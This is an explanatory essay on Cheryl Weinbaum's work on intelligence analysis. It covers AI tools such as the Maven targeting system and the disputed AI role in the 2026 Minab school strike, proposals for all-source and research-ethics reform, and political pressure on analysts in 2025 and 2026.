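Accepting false AI output is a more immediate danger. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that a person used false claims from an AI model in an analysis. If the account is accurate, having a human author was not enough to keep the false claims out. A single second-hand case can't show how often this happens.

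Contributors to the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, disagree about how much AI will be able to do. In 2023 it published John Galascione's *The End of Human Intelligence Analysis—Better Start Preparing*. In 2024 Zachery Tyson Brown argued there, in a passage Mulligan quotes, that no amount of data will let a model forecast genuinely new events. Mulligan's own article considers how people might communicate if they lost control of an advanced AI system. He thanks Weinbaum for comments on a draft, but she does not appear to have made any public statement about catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

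### Maven in the Iran war

Maven has grown far beyond drone video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, as Democracy Now! recounts. The data company Palantir took over, and its Maven Smart System now puts satellite images, radar, intercepts and other data on one map, suggests targets and ranks the weapons available to hit them. Claude has supplied the system's language-model functions. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, according to CSIS, an Army corps using the system needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

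The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month.

On the first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and press estimates said about 120 children were killed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data.

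Press accounts largely agree that the data was old. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted the change in 2019, using a tool with no link to the official target database. Sources told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

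AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources who said that the site probably came from a target list people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry that blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

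Both accounts could be true. If the old list fed into Maven, the software could have recommended a site that people had misclassified years earlier. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, but a person can still rely too much on the software by approving its recommendation without checking it.

To establish over-reliance, investigators would have to show that reviewers skipped a check because they trusted the software or because its pace left them no time. The public accounts don't settle either point. A slower process using the same database might also have led to a strike on the school, but pace could still have mattered. If 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in 24 hours, they would have less than half an hour for each one, even if nobody slept. Central Command had more people than that and reviewed targets beforehand, so this example only illustrates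 how quickly the time to question each target shrinks as targeting speeds up.

The strike also supports much of the 2018 diagnosis. Someone in the system had the right information, but the official database did not, and an internet search could have found the school. The reported fault was a missing link between two systems, which could be fixed without giving every analyst access to all classified information.

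Shanahan, now retired, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and warned in Albergotti's article about "short-circuiting critical human review". He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. That loss of skill began before Maven could have caused it. These are his views, not necessarily Weinbaum's.

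The war also raises doubt about the value of speed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the first attack, Iran was still hitting American forces in the region. Boyd's loop gives an advantage only if the faster side has also understood the situation. If it hasn't, faster software can repeat the same misunderstanding many times a day.

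Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts get more open-source information about civilian activity nearby. Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the military's authoritative databases.

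## How would she protect the quality of analysis?

Better software and more public data help only if someone weighs the evidence honestly and can tell a policymaker what it shows. Weinbaum and her co-authors have proposed changes to how agencies work. As a sole author, she has also argued that every intelligence officer has an ethical duty to work well, whatever the agency does.

### Changing the institutions

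In *Options for Strengthening All-Source Intelligence*, Weinbaum, Knopp and colleagues (2022) address long-standing problems with open sources, analytic tradecraft and politicization (bending intelligence judgments to suit a political preference). They start from the premise that foreign attacks on the United States are frequent. They want analysts to notice foreign interference and disinformation sooner, and agencies to send unclassified assessments to everyone who needs them, including private companies. They also want better protection against politicization.

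Spotting campaigns sooner depends partly on public sources. Weinbaum complained in her 2021 op-ed, which RAND republished, that plans and algorithms for collecting unclassified sources on a large scale already existed, and that "inertia alone is not solving this problem". But an agency that flags campaigns earlier will also flag more Americans who simply agree with a foreign government. It needs staff to check what it flags and rules about what information it may keep on people it wrongly flagged.

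Unclassified warnings have drawbacks too. Suppose a foreign state is probing a water company's network, and nobody at the company has a security clearance. A warning that "a foreign actor may target utilities" is safe to send but nearly useless. The engineers need to know which addresses the attack comes from, and that detail might show the attacker what American intelligence has seen. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by writing from public sources, but then they must leave out anything found only in secret sources.

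Wider circulation could reduce politicization or make it worse. A public assessment that contradicts a president is more embarrassing than a secret one, so officials have more reason to pressure the analysts who wrote it. But outsiders can compare a public assessment with the evidence, and would notice if its conclusion suddenly changed.

Analysts also need somewhere to do unclassified work. Most work in secure rooms, or SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). In *Moving to the Unclassified*, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018) asked whether agencies could move some unclassified work outside them. They reviewed studies of telework, examined seven federal agencies that already worked outside government buildings, and interviewed staff at NGA. They found no law at the time that stopped intelligence agencies from doing unclassified work outside a SCIF. The obstacles were agency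 policies, unsuitable technology and managers' doubts about remote staff.

Weinbaum and colleagues did not promise that moving work out of secure buildings would save money. An agency might need fewer clearances and keep its employees longer, but it would have to pay for remote log-ons, collaboration software and ways to move files between systems. They suggested basing the decision on other factors, such as access to outside experts and the ability to keep working in an emergency. They also wanted clear guides to what is classified, so that employees at home don't have to guess. The change would remove one of the inconveniences that discourage analysts from using public information. It suits an open-source specialist better than an all-source analyst, who would lose access to classified evidence outside the building.

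### How scientists write and enforce ethical rules

Weinbaum has also studied how the scientific profession gets its members to behave well. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence community, sponsored *Ethics in Scientific Research* (Weinbaum, Landree and colleagues, 2019). Weinbaum and her colleagues wanted to help researchers in new fields, and to help governments encourage ethical research without driving research to countries with looser rules.

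The team collected the 200 most-cited articles that matched its search on research ethics and kept the 103 that were relevant. It added 44 professional codes of conduct, tagged all 147 documents by topic, and held 15 interviews and consultations with experts. Of the documents, 78 came from medicine, veterinary science and biology, and seven came from computer science. Citation counts also favour older work, as the team acknowledged. The results are therefore more reliable for medicine than for young fields.

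Weinbaum and colleagues identified ten principles that are generally common across disciplines:

- **The research itself:** duty to society.
- **Researchers' conduct:** avoiding conflicts of interest, integrity, nondiscrimination, professional competence, and professional discipline, which includes mentoring others and promoting ethical behaviour.
- **Treatment of participants:** informed consent, beneficence (concern for participants' welfare), nonexploitation, privacy and confidentiality, and again nondiscrimination.

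Mathematicians' codes may leave out informed consent because mathematicians have no research participants, but competence applies in every field. The team quotes the statistician Douglas Altman, who compared researchers who use the wrong techniques with doctors who give the wrong treatment. The principles can also conflict. Scientists still argue about whether to use data from Nazi experiments, because the data might benefit society but came from the abuse of prisoners.

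Many of these rules followed a scandal. The Nuremberg trials led to a code for experiments on people, and the Tuskegee Study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, led to further safeguards. Other rules came with new fields, such as experimental psychology, or with changing attitudes to privacy. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964, gives researchers a common standard even in countries with weak rules of their own.

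Enforcement varies widely. A court can send a researcher to prison and a certifying body can stop a doctor from practising, but a scientific society can often only expel a member, whose career may continue unaffected. Journals can retract an article but rarely see how the author did the research. A university that should investigate a famous scientist may benefit from that scientist's reputation. Weinbaum and colleagues conclude that codes are "necessary but insufficient", and that researchers also need training, good mentors and workplaces that support ethical conduct.

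One of the newer problems the report discusses is risk to bystanders. An expert panel considered whether researchers could deliberately infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus. A volunteer who consented might then infect a sexual partner who had not, and the partner might be pregnant. Large datasets create a similar problem when analysts use them to identify people who never agreed to take part.

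The report discusses AI only briefly. It mentions that two large professional societies for engineers and computer scientists had updated their codes to deal with AI, and that self-driving vehicles record passers-by. The team chose to study how scientists conduct research and not what others later do with the results, including military uses. That kept the project manageable, but many people would consider the eventual use the more important ethical question for AI research with an intelligence sponsor.

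### Tradecraft as a personal duty

In *Intelligence Officers Have an Ethical Responsibility to Use Tradecraft*, Weinbaum (2024) argues that choosing the right tools and methods is a matter of ethics as well as skill. She says officers have a duty to keep learning about tradecraft and apply it properly, to speak up when others use it badly or not at all, and to teach anyone who asks for help or doesn't know to ask.

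Federal News Network's *Ethics and intelligence* (2025), a podcast interview with Weinbaum, presents the case for this. According to the programme's description, many professions have a code of ethics but the intelligence community has none, and recent intelligence failures came from bad tradecraft. The claim about codes is too strong if taken literally, because the US government has already given intelligence personnel various ethical guidelines, which *Connecting the Intelligence Ethics Debate to Practice* examines. Still, having guidelines is different from belonging to a profession that can strike off its members, as medicine can.

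The claim about failures is hard to test, partly because so much of the record is secret. Hindsight can also make almost any wrong judgment look like bad tradecraft, even though a careful analyst can still be wrong about a foreign leader who hasn't made up his mind.

Weinbaum applies the duties to everyone in every intelligence discipline, whether military or civilian, senior or junior, government employee or contractor. This makes practical sense because an analyst at another agency may repeat a collector's exaggeration of how much a source knows, with no way to detect it. A junior contractor may be the only person who has listened to the original recording.

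She also says that officers can't hand this responsibility to technology, an ombudsman or a senior manager, or treat ICD 203 as a checklist that replaces it. An invented example shows why. An analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign army is calling up its reserves, and asks an AI tool whether it is. The tool answers that four sources report a call-up, but doesn't identify them. If each report is three times as likely to appear when the call-up is real as when it isn't, four independent reports would raise the chance to about 95 per cent.

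The analyst then traces the sources. Three are news sites that copied the same social media post, and the fourth is an intercepted phone call. With only two independent reports, the chance is about 69 per cent. If the analyst also disregards the post because nobody knows who wrote it, the chance falls to about 43 per cent. The tool's summary would have made an uncertain claim look nearly certain, even though the summary contained no invented facts.

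The tool could not be relied on to catch this error, because its way of counting caused it. A manager would see a tidy draft citing four sources, and an ombudsman might hear about the problem only if someone complained. The draft could even pass a quick check against ICD 203, since it describes its sources, states a probability and mentions an alternative. The analyst is best placed to find the error, but would need to learn how the tool selects sources and then trace them. The analyst would then speak up by telling the people who run the tool, which might disappoint a boss who preferred 95 per cent, and teach by showing colleagues how to make the same check.

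According to Federal News Network's description, officers must understand the technology they use and its limits. They can't meet that standard completely, because even developers can't fully explain some AI outputs. It is more realistic to expect officers to know what mistakes a tool tends to make and to keep untraceable claims out of an assessment. At the University of Virginia event *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI*, one speaker warned of "rapidity and recency bias" in AI models. In the example, a model with such a bias might favour three fresh copies of a post over an old report that the army calls up reserves every autumn. Another panellist, the former intelligence executive Wayne McCool, expected AI to help analysts judge their confidence if experts integrated it properly.

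Agencies can make the duty much easier to carry out. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief proposes that sourcing standards also cover the data an AI tool used, the prompts it received and the reasons for choosing that model. With such a record, the analyst might find the copied post in a minute. The article also warns that tradecraft can become "performative", which is similar to the danger Weinbaum sees in checklists.

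*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* raises a more basic doubt about three assumptions behind ICD 203: that people can apply its standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces more accurate judgments. Weinbaum doesn't need the first two to defend her position, since she wants officers to do more than follow the directive. But she does need some version of the third, because a duty to use careful methods would be much weaker if they didn't make analysts right more often.

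### Can a personal duty withstand political pressure?

Weinbaum accepts that better tradecraft will not cure politicization. Several disputes in 2025 show how hard the problem is. In *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, Tompkins describes three of them without taking a side.

In May, senior leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, lost their posts after an assessment of a Venezuelan gang contradicted the administration's public position. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said the dismissals were needed to end "weaponization and politicization". Veteran intelligence officials said the council's leaders had been punished for refusing a political request to "relook" the analysis.

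In June, President Trump rejected the agencies' March assessment that Iran was not then trying to build a nuclear weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence at the time, said people had taken the assessment out of context. She agreed with Trump that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months". The ranking member of the Senate intelligence committee said he was "hugely concerned" about political interference. The two assessments are compatible if taken literally, because one is about what Iran was doing and the other is about what it could do. Analysts with good tradecraft keep those questions separate, but they can't make a president give both answers equal weight.

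A former analyst points out in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that policymakers are free to dismiss an intelligence judgment, and that this friction is normal. Politicization begins when someone distorts the judgment.

The July dispute concerned the agencies' assessment that Russia secretly worked to help Trump in the 2016 election. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the agencies did not claim his campaign had colluded. CIA Director John Ratcliffe declassified a review of the assessment's tradecraft and said agency heads had "created a politically charged environment" that led to an unusual process. The assessment's principal author, now retired, denied any interference from above in the Russia findings and called the release a political move to placate Trump.

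Both sides in that dispute could invoke Weinbaum's duty to speak up. Analysts should have objected in 2016 if Ratcliffe is right, or to the use of the review in 2025 if the author is right. Someone independent has to determine which account is true by checking the assessment against the evidence and examining how the agencies produced it.

The ombudsman is supposed to provide something like this. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the law requires ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and independent of political considerations. Zulauf, in *From a Former ODNI Ombudsperson Perspective*, describes the job as giving people a venue for resolving possible cases of politicization, and writes that objectivity sometimes depends on "personal courage". But the Director of National Intelligence appointed him, and the director's own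 office was a party to the Venezuelan dispute. An ombudsman in that position may find it hard to protect analysts. This supports Weinbaum's view that officers can't leave the problem to an ombudsman, but an officer who speaks up alone has even less protection.

Dissent can have serious consequences. A former insider writing in Lawfare describes senior officers fired in public and clearances revoked for dissent, and an officer without a clearance can do very little intelligence work. The Steady State's *Steady State Quick Hit Politicization* summarises a panel where former officials worried about weak whistleblower protection and closer electronic monitoring of analysts. Ratcliffe describes the changes differently. Just Security quotes him as saying that the CIA was restructuring to remove "well-documented politicization" by "bad actors in the past".

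The argument continued into 2026, when the CIA retracted several earlier intelligence reports. *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) defended one of them, on women's role in white supremacist violence, as strong analysis. An analyst trying to fulfill the duties Weinbaum describes now has to consider that a later director may withdraw the work because its quality is poor or its subject is unwelcome.

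Political pressure on analysts predates Trump. The Intercept (2024) describes a separate RAND study that also gave examples from the Obama years. John Gentry, a former DIA analyst, said superiors had told analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy. He also described "politicization by omission", in which analysts left out subjects because the results might displease their superiors. A duty to speak up is especially hard to apply to these omissions, because colleagues may never learn that a subject was left out.

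Tompkins argues that ICD 203 helps with unconscious bias but was never enough to stop deliberate political bias. He suggests publishing the evidence for and against every competing hypothesis, and recording why analysts discounted a source. Agencies could also publish narrow findings separately. Before the Iraq war, for example, they could have published one paper on whether Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges and another on whether it was restarting its nuclear programme. Officials could still choose the evidence they liked, but other readers would see what they had ignored.

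The drawback is that policymakers would get longer papers and fewer clear answers. A president who must decide today whether to order a strike needs to know which hypothesis the analysts believe. Tompkins accepts that his approach is second best, but a hedged paper may still be more useful than a clear one that a political appointee blocks.

Weinbaum's duties should work best against honest mistakes, when a colleague who points out a copied source can expect a fair hearing. To resist deliberate pressure, officers also need secure jobs and a reviewer whom the Director of National Intelligence can't remove. Congress could appoint that reviewer for a fixed term, but the party in control could then choose someone friendly to it.
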